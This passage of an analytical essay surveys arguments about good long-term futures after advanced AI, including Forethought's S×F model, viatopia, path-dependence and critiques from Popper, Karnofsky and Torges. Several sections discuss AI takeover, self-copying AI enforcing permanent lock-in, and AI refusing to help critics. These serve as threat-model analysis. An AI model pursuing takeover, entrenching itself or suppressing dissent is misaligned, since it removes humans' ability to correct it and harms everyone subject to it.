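According to the survey, the visions' most important shortcoming is that hardly any of them explain how to get from the present to the future they describe. The survey predicts that most bad outcomes will start while AI is advancing quickly, institutions for cooperation are incomplete and it is unsettled who will hold power. What people do then will decide which futures remain available, so a vision that leaves out this period gives them very little to act on. *AI 2040* is an exception, since most of it is about the transition.

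Whichever vision people choose, the survey recommends better tools for reasoning, forecasting, negotiating and coordinating, because nearly all the visions would benefit from them. On this view, money for forecasting tools also helps people reach good end states.

### What company leaders have described

Laine and Hinder thought that visions of AI's benefits had shrunk as the technology came closer. Some safety researchers were so worried about extinction that they thought of little else, people in policy avoided radical ideas for fear of looking weird, and machine learning research had turned attention to concrete problems. That left AI companies to do much of the imagining.

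Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) mainly lists benefits. He assumes humanity has dealt with the risks and asks what AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most fields could achieve in five to ten years. He covers physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. The survey describes the usual view among company leaders as "cure cancer, solve energy", which is a little unfair to him because two of his five subjects are political and social.

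He also explains why he and Anthropic usually say more about risks than about benefits. He argues that markets will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the risks depend on what people choose to do. He adds that a company praising its own product can sound like a propagandist, and that talk of radical futures puts many people off. None of these reasons concerns time spent on forecasting. The first is a serious argument for the present division of effort, but it applies better to cures than to good government, which markets are unlikely to supply.

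Fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote about the dangers of the transition, which he called a "rite of passage". His first essay had described a civilisation that came through it safely. Together the essays answer part of the survey's complaint, but people with a plan for defeating risks still need a way to choose among the futures that remain.

Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), predicts abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He goes slightly beyond listing benefits by proposing to solve alignment first, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it. The second step is close to one of the conditions for viatopia. He wants users to have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on", and says the world should start discussing those bounds soon, but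 he doesn't propose any bounds or a way of choosing them.

In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying that he was thinking about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence for the first time in more than a decade. Since then, he has mostly talked about how to control its development. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026) reported that in October he told his staff about three proposals. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the same report, describes them in more detail. An international agency like the one for atomic energy could inspect the most capable systems, the leading laboratories could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others. Altman preferred the agency and opposed the single dominant company, but he also said that OpenAI could not afford to fall behind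 its competitors.

At the end of November, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase. This proposal is more definite than anything in Altman's 2025 essay. It concerns how fast AI should advance and who can slow it down, and it would suit people with almost any end state in mind.

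Some people who build AI seem to have an even less specific vision. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence exists. Teslo, a writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, found such views common there. She also discusses an essay by Scott Alexander, who, as she understands him, would ask a fully aligned, godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. This single-step procedure is very close to what MacAskill called reckless in 2018. The outcome would depend on whether the AI was aligned, and on who had the authority to decide that it was. Teslo doubts that democracy would mean much in such a world, and she had expected a clearer account of the future people are taking such risks to reach.

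### Turning a condition into something an observer could check

Almost anyone could accept MacAskill's condition that "a wide variety of futures remain possible", but he doesn't say which futures count or what would make one possible, so nobody could check whether the condition is met.

A researcher could begin by replacing "futures" with a list, asking large religious, political and philosophical movements what they hope for and writing down thirty answers. She could then call a future possible if its supporters could still bring it about within fifty years by persuasion and legal means, without permission from any one ruler, company or AI system. She can't observe that directly, but she can observe things it depends on. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

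| What has to remain true | What to check each year | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can overrule everyone else | The largest share of the world's AI computing power that one company or government controls | More than half |
| Later generations can undo big decisions | The steps for amending each major law or treaty on AI and space | A treaty that nobody can amend |
| People can leave | How many people try to move to a differently governed society, and how many succeed | Most attempts fail |
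| People can argue for change | Whether critics can publish, organise and stand for office | Arrests, or AI systems that refuse to help critics |
| Resources remain available | The share of resources beyond Earth that already has a permanent owner | A sharp rise within a few years |

Forecasters could work with most of these. For example, "Will one company or government control more than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2035?" has a definite answer, so forecasters' predictions could be compared using Brier scores. The second row might be the easiest to check, since treaties are public documents.

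Moral disagreement comes back as soon as the researcher chooses which futures to list. One movement may want a single religion to govern everyone, and another may want people to own digital minds. If she includes these futures, her measure improves whenever it becomes easier to enslave digital minds. If she leaves them out, she has already decided that some futures are bad, and members of those movements will reasonably object that her measure isn't neutral.

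It arises again when she counts the people who try to leave. The survey points out that designers could create digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go. A society full of such minds would pass the test in the third row perfectly. Whether this is a flaw in the test depends on whether digital minds matter morally and what we owe them.

The remaining difficulty is combining the results. Suppose two societies are each marked out of ten for how easily people can reverse decisions and how easily they can leave. The first gets 9 and 4, and the second gets 6 and 8. If both qualities count equally, the second society scores higher, by 7 to 6.5. If reversibility counts for 70% of the total, the first scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.6. A liberal pluralist would probably give more weight to leaving, and a supporter of the long reflection to reversibility. They could agree on every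 measurement and still disagree about which society had kept more futures open. They could put the weights to a vote, but they would then have to agree on who may vote, including whether digital minds may.

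## Why do some researchers say this work is neglected?

People can think that too few researchers work on good futures without agreeing on what a good future is. They only have to believe that humanity will probably fall far short of the best future it could have, and that hardly anyone is trying to change this. Forethought has argued for both beliefs in detail.

### The value of the future as S × F

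Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) takes the point of view of longtermists, who think that the best actions available today are those with the best effects on the far future. It splits the expected value of the future after 2100 into two cases:

EV = P(survival) × EV(if humanity survives) + P(no survival) × EV(if it does not)

"Survival" means that nothing happens by 2100 to lock in a future worth almost nothing, so the second product is about zero and drops out. Humanity would also have to survive later centuries. Forethought assumes that nobody can affect the chance of that today, so it scales the value of every option equally and doesn't change which is best. That leaves

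EV ≈ S × F

where S (Surviving) is the probability of survival and F (Flourishing) is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. Extinction has a value of 0. A "best feasible" future, so good that humanity has only a one in 10,000 chance of matching it, has a value of 1, or 100%.

A future is "worth almost nothing" if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Forethought chose this range instead of exactly zero because a world run by misaligned AI systems would probably have a little value. If the cutoff were exactly zero, humanity would count as "surviving" such a takeover, and preventing one would count as work on flourishing (F), as it did in the EA Forum's debate week.

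To illustrate the model, Forethought supposes that S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to that figure, while raising F by one point adds 0.8, eight times as much.

Forethought prefers to compare the effects of cutting the shortfalls in S (the chance of survival) and F (the value of the future if we survive) by the same percentage. S is 80%, which is 20 points short of its maximum, so a 1% cut in the shortfall raises S by 0.2 points and the value of the future by 0.02 points. F is 10%, which is 90 points short, so a 1% cut raises F by 0.9 points and the value of the future by 0.72 points, or 36 times as much. Removing every risk to survival would raise the value of the future from 8% to 10%, and so would raising F from 10% to 12.5%.

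### How much depends on F

In the second comparison, Flourishing is a bigger problem than Surviving by a factor of S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F. Forethought's published examples range from 1.9, when S is 65% and F is 50%, to 9,801, when S is 99% and F is 1%. The table gives some of the values in between and adds a more optimistic F.

| F | Ratio if S is 65% | Ratio if S is 80% | Ratio if S is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
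| 1% | 184 | 396 | 9,801 |
| 5% | 35 | 76 | 1,881 |
| 10% | 17 | 36 | 891 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 4 | 99 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 11 |

If S is 80%, lowering F from 10% to 1% makes the ratio eleven times larger, while raising F to 90% makes Surviving the bigger problem. The figure of 9,801 depends on two extreme assumptions: near-certain survival and a very disappointing future. The ratio is much smaller for people who are pessimistic about survival. If S and F are both 10%, the two problems are equally large.

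Forethought settles on a ratio of roughly 100. With S at 80%, that requires an F of just under 4%.

F is also much harder to estimate than S. To support its view of S, Forethought cites a survey of AI researchers, Metaculus questions and the Forecasting Research Institute's existential risk tournament. It cites nothing comparable for its view of F, which it bases on philosophical argument. The case for more work on good futures therefore depends partly on risk forecasts.

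### Why Forethought thinks F is low

An F of 10% is a surprising estimate, given how Forethought defines value. A future is worth 10% if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all free and very happy. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that even this world could be only a small fraction as good as the best feasible future, though they admit that this isn't intuitively obvious.

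Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single mistake can ruin a future that seems excellent to the people living in it. Society might treat digital minds as property. If it gives them votes instead, they would soon outnumber humans, and anything distinctively valuable about human life could disappear. People might also fill the universe with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a terrible loss if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. But if only pleasure matters, it would be a waste to fill the universe with rich, varied, human-like lives. They suspect, as Yudkowsky does, that people today accept a practice as wrong as slavery, and their main example is factory farming.

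In one model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, so a low score on any one lowers the total. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average score on each is 0.5, but the expected product is only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. One future in a thousand reaches 0.48, and the average future is worth about 6.5% of one that good.

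That result depends on assumptions that nobody can check. The average future would be worth 26% of the one-in-a-thousand future if there were two factors instead of five, and about 2% if there were ten. The factors also may not be independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make better decisions about space too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average would rise from 6.5% to 17%.

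Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine which moral views would make a near-best future easy to reach. Many views imply that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on such a view a perfect society that never left the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Views on which value has a ceiling seem to make a very good future easier to reach, because a modest civilisation could get close to the ceiling. But much depends on how they count bad things, and some add up the good and the bad separately. On one version, a single star's worth of misery among 10²² stars would remove more than half of the achievable value.

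Other views subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, which makes a near-best future fairly easy to reach. But these views have a strange consequence. If the good and bad in a vast universe exactly cancel out, so that it is no better than extinction, adding one happy solar system could make it nearly as good as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, though some readers may find it easier to accept than the claim that a common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing.

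### Would people aim for the best future?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers build aeroplanes all the time. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that most future people probably would not aim at the best future in the same way.

Superintelligent advisers could correct people's mistakes of fact and logic. But people may not ask whether their values are wrong, just as politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. Moral truths, if they exist, may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up agreeing.

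Wealth might help, because someone who already has everything she wants for herself may spend the rest on making the world better, even if she cares about that only slightly. Billionaires' giving is weak evidence against this. They hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade between people with different values. As in the stratified utopia, two groups that want different things could each get nearly everything they want. A majority content with a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and a minority who want as much wellbeing as possible could have every other galaxy. Trade works much less well if both groups want as many resources as possible for different purposes, or if a few people hold all the power. Threats could also undermine trade.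 For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does.

MacAskill put F below 1% in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Forethought reports that he raised it to nearly 10% after hearing some of these arguments, then lowered it slightly to 5–10% after studying them. With S at 80%, this revision reduces the ratio from more than 396 to between 36 and 76. Since his estimate has already changed this much, it could easily change again.

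In *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum, Moorhouse himself described views on which F could be higher. Someone might trust society to discover what is valuable, care mainly that her own part of the universe goes well and that nothing terrible happens elsewhere, or have ideals that other groups could satisfy with few resources. He thinks the essays make these positions harder to defend, but that they are "not totally doomed".

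He also warned that scoring futures as fractions of the best feasible one can make a wonderful world sound barren. A world with a tiny score could still contain far more joy and freedom than humanity has ever had.

The model also assumes that F is positive. If the average future were worse than no future, raising S would do harm and the case for improving F would be stronger. Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left bad futures out to keep the argument focused, and they don't consider such futures very unlikely.

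### What a rescue reveals about the world

Raising S may be worth less than the basic model implies, because a world that needs rescuing is probably in a bad state. Forethought illustrates this with a world equally likely to be well or badly run.

| | Well-run world | Badly run world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |

Suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The probability that the world is badly run is then 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02), or 95%, and the expected value of F is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. A point of S is therefore worth about a fifth of what it seemed when F was 10%, and a point of F is worth about 42 times as much as a point of S, rather than eight times.

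F falls less when the two worlds are more alike. If the risks were 25% and 15%, the average would still be 20%, but learning that a rescue was needed would lower F only to about 8%.

Forethought gives one reason why F might rise instead, which is that AI algorithms much more efficient than today's may be possible. These would make AI dangerous faster, and so make takeover more likely, but they would also let a civilisation that survived create more value with each computer. A civilisation rescued from takeover would therefore be more likely to have this greater potential. Forethought thinks the first effect is stronger but accepts that this is debatable.

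A low chance of survival also makes it harder for researchers to work out what would improve the worlds that do survive. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely*, a LessWrong post, argues that if survival is unlikely, those worlds will be strange ones where familiar trends and assumptions no longer hold.

Forethought thinks that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation. It also gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no life from Earth did. This makes human extinction a smaller loss than it seems. It also lowers F, because some of what humanity achieves would only replace what aliens would have done. For example, if F is 10% before counting aliens, and they would otherwise have used half the resources equally well, F falls to 7.7%.

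### Why few people would pay for a near-best future

Forethought's main argument about neglect is that people already want to survive. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. At that rate, an American would pay $10,000 to avoid a 0.1% chance of being killed. Forethought puts the total for the whole country at more than $1 trillion. Nobody expects the country to spend that much, but as evidence of the danger grows, some of this demand should lead to spending and political attention.

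Few people feel strongly about how later generations use distant galaxies, or about whether a misaligned AI that kills everyone goes on to do something worthwhile. Forethought expects such problems to stay neglected even if they become pressing. It also finds neglected problems within popular causes. Many people worry about autocracy, for instance, but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI.

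Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, after adjusting money and labour for quality. It calls this a "rough guesstimate" and gives no count of staff or spending to support it. Its researchers work on Flourishing and raise money for that work, so they have an interest in concluding that it is neglected.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), another member of the organisation, gave a more extreme estimate in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, putting the number of people working specifically on a near-best long-term future at "around ten". McAleese's count of the AI safety field, 1,100 people, is 110 times as many. But the estimate excludes anyone whose work improves the distant future as a side effect, such as people who campaign for justice, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't say who the ten are.

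The gap may also be narrowing. According to *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, longtermists used to focus on events that would kill everyone, but now pay much more attention to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. Preventing a dictatorship counts as work on F if life under the dictator would still have some value. The post questions the shift because it seems extremely hard to predictably affect the world trillions of years from now, and extinction is the clearest exception.

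Forethought's estimates of scale and neglectedness don't settle how much effort Flourishing deserves, even if they are right. Forethought guesses that work on Flourishing is also 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on Surviving, which roughly cancels its greater neglectedness but leaves the hundredfold difference in scale. Yet Forethought concludes only that work on Flourishing is at least "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on Surviving, and MacAskill says his doubts about tractability stop him from ranking it higher.

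### The case against focusing only on existential risk

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) challenges the principle Bostrom called Maxipok, under which people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

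Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome, could recommend the worse of two options. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%. If the future without that loss is worth 100 units, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Maxipok still recommends accepting it, because doing so removes the risk of extinction.

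Forethought separates the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The gain from an action is

(new P − old P) × old K + new P × (new K − old K)

The first part is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. In the example, the world government gains one unit from existential impact and loses five from trajectory impact.

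Maxipok would still be a good rule if every likely future were either nearly worthless or extremely good. Forethought considers three reasons to expect this. Any reasonably good society might eventually reach the best future, there might be a low limit on how good a future can be, or the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that the rest are nearly worthless by comparison.

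The third reason is awkward for Forethought, because *No Easy Eutopia* used a similar claim to argue that F is low. If the best use of a galaxy is thousands of times better than an ordinary good use, most pleasant futures are worth almost nothing by comparison, and the future's value depends on whether people choose the best use. The 2025 essay said the claim that most uses fall far short of the best was fairly robust. The 2026 paper tests the stronger claim that the best use is more than a thousand times better than most others, without endorsing or rejecting it.

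Forethought replies that different groups might divide up the universe. If people who pursue the best use of resources control 30% of them, the future is worth at least 30% of its potential. Raising their share to 31% would add a percentage point of that potential without preventing any catastrophe.

Such improvements matter in the long run only if they last. Forethought thinks they could, because an AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself, keep backups and check that its goals had not changed. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, so the first division of space might be permanent. Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, so it suggests widening the focus from existential risks to "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

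A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum post about the paper, objected that most bad kinds of lock-in would leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. On this view, those kinds of lock-in would count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

The objection also affects the S × F model, because the ratio depends on where Forethought draws the line between surviving and not surviving. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a worthless future, a 60% chance of one worth 1% and a 20% chance of one worth 37%. Under Forethought's definition, S is 80%, F is 10% and Flourishing is 36 times as big a problem as Surviving. If any future worth less than 10% counts as a catastrophe, S falls to 20%, F rises to 37% and Surviving becomes the bigger problem by a factor of about 2.3, even though the possible futures are the same.

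### Does the argument support end-state work?

Low F is a reason to improve the future, but most ways of doing that don't involve describing an end state. Bentham's Bulldog summarises eleven kinds of action that Forethought recommends, including preventing coups, putting time limits on international agreements, securing rights for AI systems and making rules for settling space. Describing a good society is not one of them, though people who choose values for AI systems or divide up space would need some idea of one. MacAskill would aim for viatopia rather than a particular end state.

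The best argument for end-state work is that a near-best future is a narrow target. People are unlikely to hit it by accident, so someone has to find out what it would involve. But one reader of *Better Futures Discussion Thread* rejected the comparison with a target. The reader pictured society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and thought the priority should be to improve the ship. Forethought itself thinks humanity will probably miss the best future even if people aim for it, while better institutions and moral reasoning would at least make life better along the way. The reader's objection applies to designing an ideal society, but much less to end-state work on good procedures, which is one way to improve the ship.

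The argument also includes no comparison between end-state work and forecasting. Forecasters can help raise both S and F. On Forethought's illustrative numbers, a year of forecasting that raised S by 0.008 percentage points would do as much good as a year of end-state work that raised F by 0.001 points, but Forethought doesn't estimate either effect.

Forethought says that better estimates of S and F would be valuable for setting priorities. Estimating S is risk forecasting. Estimating F requires both forecasting and a view of how good the best feasible future would be, which only end-state work can supply.

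## Why do others say it is premature?

Someone can accept that humanity will probably fall far short of its best possible future and still think it is too early to study what that future would be. Some critics want to secure survival first, and others expect wiser people or better AI to do the work later. Some of their objections apply only to a detailed design for a society, while others also apply to a modest aim like viatopia, a state in which society is on track for a near-best future but hasn't yet chosen one.

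### Survival first

The case for putting survival first is that extinction is permanent. If all intelligent life dies out, nobody is left to repair the loss, whereas later generations may undo almost anything else that people do now. Longtermists say that such effects "wash out". For example, a reformer who improved the laws of Florence in 1300 could not have predicted how this would affect anyone in 2026. On this view, people who want to help the far future should work on survival.

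MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this argument also undermines the long-run case against an AI takeover. AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own. If nobody can predict whether one civilisation will be better than another, nobody can say that a takeover would be bad in the long run. Most people who put survival first badly want to prevent a takeover, so they must think they can tell some better futures from worse ones. He also suggests that, for someone who thinks another species or aliens might replace humanity and do just as well, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears.

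His main argument is that some other events this century could have effects about as lasting as extinction. He looks for effects that could easily have turned out differently, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be. He calls this persistent path-dependence. He avoids the term "lock-in" because it suggests that nobody can leave, and a ruling group that could change its society but never chooses to would shape the future just as much.

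No regime has lasted for ever, but MacAskill thinks the past is a poor guide to whether one could. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control because they died, because their successors wanted different things, or because inventions, invaders and rebels surprised them. Advanced AI could remove each of these causes. With such technology, Stalin might have uploaded his mind and put a copy in every post in the Politburo and the army. A dictator who could design citizens to approve of him would need no secret police. Rebels and invaders would have little chance against a single dominant power with superintelligent planners, and new inventions would stop disrupting the political order once people had discovered nearly everything.

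Some of these changes could do harm in a free society too. If moral progress happens partly because children reject their parents' views, parents who can choose their children's values may end it without meaning to. A religious believer could alter her own mind so that no evidence would shake her faith, and social pressure might push others to do the same with their political beliefs.

A government could secure permanent power in stages. It could entrench itself for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The table uses invented numbers to show why it matters that each period is longer than the last. In each case the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years.

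| Years | Chance of survival if every period lasts ten years, with a 10% risk in each | If each period is twice as long as the last, with a 10% risk in each | If the periods double and the risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 310 | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 10,230 | almost 0% | 35% | 81% |

The first case looks roughly like history so far. In the others, a government that is never perfectly secure still has a good chance of lasting ten thousand years.

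MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value (how widely its possible values are spread). He expects events other than human extinction or AI takeover to account for most of that reduction. He doesn't derive the estimate, and it depends partly on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. He cites Metaculus forecasts that give a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

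The reply refutes the claim that only survival can have lasting effects. It is weaker on his third condition, because an effect can last without anyone knowing whether it is good. MacAskill argues that a world dictatorship would probably be especially bad, because people who seize that much power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and because a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. But he also mentions that either the United States or China could come to dominate the world. That would matter for a very long time, and people would disagree bitterly about which was better.

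His estimate also leaves two thirds of the variance unsettled in 2100, so many questions about the ideal society can wait even if he is right. Others can't, because they concern decisions people may make during the transition, such as who may claim other star systems or what a constitution enforced by AI should allow. Putting survival first is still a good reason not to design the society of the year 10,000, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore those early decisions.

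### Utopias that went wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper, who recommended piecemeal engineering, made the classic case against designing ideal societies. In his 1940 lecture *Ideal and reality in society*, he described a utopian politician who reasons that he must settle on the ideal state before he does anything else, because every rational action needs an aim. Popper found this argument convincing at first sight, and thought that made it more dangerous.

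He objected that rebuilding a society takes longer than one leader's lifetime, and that people's ideals change in the meantime. Their sacrifices may turn out to have taken them away from what they now want, and if they change direction, the same thing can happen again. Rebuilding also makes life worse for many people for years, so the leaders have to ignore complaints, including those that would have shown them the plan was failing. An engineer can plan a whole factory on paper because earlier engineers made and corrected many small mistakes, but nobody has that kind of experience with whole societies.

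Under Popper's piecemeal approach, politicians would reform one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts. If such a reform fails, it does limited harm and is fairly easy to correct.

Popper opposed carrying out a blueprint for the whole of society at once, but he did not object to thinking about ideals. His piecemeal reformer "may or may not have a blueprint of society before his mind", and he accepted that people have achieved many things once dismissed as utopian. So his argument, though strong against a government that tries to build someone's utopia, is weak against a philosopher who writes about it.

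Popper's method also requires that people can correct their mistakes. If MacAskill is right about path-dependence, some choices during the transition won't be correctable. A permanent division of the galaxies, for example, couldn't be tried on a small scale and then adjusted. Someone who agrees with Popper therefore has a reason to ask what would keep piecemeal reform possible after AGI. Critics would have to be free to speak, laws would have to be changeable, and no group could be strong enough to ignore everyone else. These conditions are close to a description of viatopia, so Popper's argument supports some modest targets.

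Popper's doubts about knowledge also apply to forecasting. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he argued that nobody can predict the general course of history, because new knowledge changes society and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. This argument applies less to forecasters who give only probabilities. But anyone who rejects end-state work because the future is unknowable should also be wary of forecasts about 2100.

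Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explains the bad reputation of utopias differently. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), he argued that even a good society sounds bad when someone describes it in detail. It sounds dull because it has so little conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction, humour and friendship from struggling with things. Everybody seems to live the same way, because a writer can picture only a few ways of life. It also feels alien, because readers miss things about their own lives that they could not easily name.

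Karnofsky tested several utopias on a few hundred people, and none averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The most popular described a rich society where everyone was free to do as they liked. One built around government scored very badly, though most of the participants were on the political left. Karnofsky concluded that an abstract utopia of free choice offends fewer people but gives them nothing to picture, while a concrete one gives them something to dislike.

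Karnofsky also thinks that today's world is probably much better than the world of a thousand years ago, or perhaps even fifty years ago, yet a description of it would have horrified most people living then. This weakens the argument from failed utopias. If people in the past would have been wrong to reject our world, disgust at a distant society is poor evidence that the society is bad. The argument works only if later generations are better judges than earlier ones, which is plausible for slavery but harder to show in general. Karnofsky advised people to keep trying, and he proposed a way around the dilemma in a second essay, *Visualizing Utopia*.

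### Are the modest conditions neutral?

MacAskill largely accepts the case for humility. He wrote in Forethought's series on better futures that we should act as if we had "almost no idea" what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. He would aim for viatopia instead. One of its conditions in the series is that many moral views can flourish.

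Some religious communities would reject the call for reflection, and other conditions also favor some moral views over others. A very low risk of extinction is desirable only if the future is likely to be good, and some people who worry about suffering on a vast scale doubt that it will be. Letting many moral views flourish is unacceptable to someone who thinks one of those views permits an atrocity. An abolitionist, for example, would not have wanted slaveholders' morality to flourish alongside her own. Keeping futures open disadvantages people who would benefit from a quick decision, and Popper insisted that the living have a claim not to be sacrificed to a distant goal.

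Apparent neutrality can also hide a choice of moral theory. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, call this an "illusion of neutrality". Longtermists start with outcomes that nearly everyone fears, such as extinction, and put them into calculations that have no good way to count dignity or rights. Those concerns then drop out without anyone arguing against them. MacAskill says that his series doesn't require people to maximise the good at any cost, but that he has left out whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process, which matters more to many people than any of his conditions.

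So viatopia does contain values, mostly liberal ones. This is a problem for anyone who presents it as neutral, but much less of one for someone willing to defend those values openly. The values also expose viatopia to the argument from humility, since later generations might think we valued open debate too highly. But they could use that debate to say so and change course, which the inhabitants of a finished utopia could not. The argument therefore succeeds against blueprints for utopia, but it applies to modest conditions only when someone wants to make them permanent.

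### Leaving the question to better minds

In a passage quoted by Loi and colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "tempting plan" to align superintelligent AI and then rely on it to solve humanity's other problems. They think postponing work in this way makes sense in many cases. A philosopher could spend ten years on the theory of the good society, and an AI could then do better in an afternoon. But they add that some challenges will arise before superintelligence can help.

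This idea has changed how long people expect the long reflection to take. MacAskill spoke of ten thousand years in 2018, but wrote in 2026 that it might not need to take very long. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by one of his colleagues at Forethought, also expects AI to shorten it, and reports that Toby Ord never meant the original idea of a long reflection as an exact proposal. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the possibility that it could take weeks or months.

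Stefan Torges thinks they have conflated two kinds of reflection. One is learning, or forming more accurate beliefs, which AI can speed up enormously. People who want to understand the results will need longer than people who just accept them, and he expects acceptance to become normal as AI systems keep being proved right.

The other is what he calls "becoming", or changing what you value. Suppose an AI simulates your future thousands of times and tells you that, after enough reflection, you would care most about producing a certain crystal. You don't care about the crystal now, and hearing this won't make you care, because the simulated person changed by living through something you haven't. The result also depends on which kind of reflection the AI simulated. Years of meditation might leave you content with the world as it is, while years of moral philosophy might persuade you to replace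 it with computers full of blissful minds. Torges argues that there is no single authoritative method for deciding between them.

To hand the whole decision to an AI, you would first have to choose whether it should follow your present values, the values you would come to have, or the moral truth whether you liked it or not. An AI can predict what each choice would lead to, but Torges thinks it can't tell you which is right. He thinks AI systems can contribute to this kind of reflection as a friend or mentor would, at the pace of a human life.

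How much this matters depends on whether different methods of reflection would lead to different values. If nearly all sensible methods led to the same values, the choice between them would matter little, and postponing the question would work well. Torges's examples assume that the results would differ a lot, which is plausible, though nobody knows. Future AI systems might be able to test this by simulating many methods and comparing the results, but someone would still have to decide which methods were sensible enough to include.

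Postponement also requires humanity to avoid irreversible choices in the meantime, but making the world safe enough for reflection may itself require such choices. Stocker (2020) raises a similar problem in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Stocker also doubts that people could keep up the reflection for 10,000 years without harm, and suggests that moral philosophy may have to develop from ordinary life.

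The economist Robin Hanson thinks the difficulty comes from small decisions as well as big ones. In passages reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small, related choices add up within decades to changes that are enormously hard to reverse. Nobody voted to build modern life around the car, for instance, but it would now be very hard to undo. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

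Hanson's and Torges's arguments together raise a serious objection to the long reflection, even though it is a procedure and not a blueprint. A pause long enough for people's values to develop would need something close to a world government with the power to stop social change. A pause of a few months would need much less control over people's lives, but would be long enough only for learning.

If some irreversible choices can't wait, we can't leave everything to wiser successors, because people alive during the transition will make those choices with the values they have. They can leave most factual questions to AI, and probably most questions about how to use distant galaxies, but they have to decide for themselves which AI systems to trust, whose wishes those systems should consult, and who may overrule them. Research on these questions isn't premature, because they have to be settled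 before anyone else can take over.

### Does anyone know what to do?

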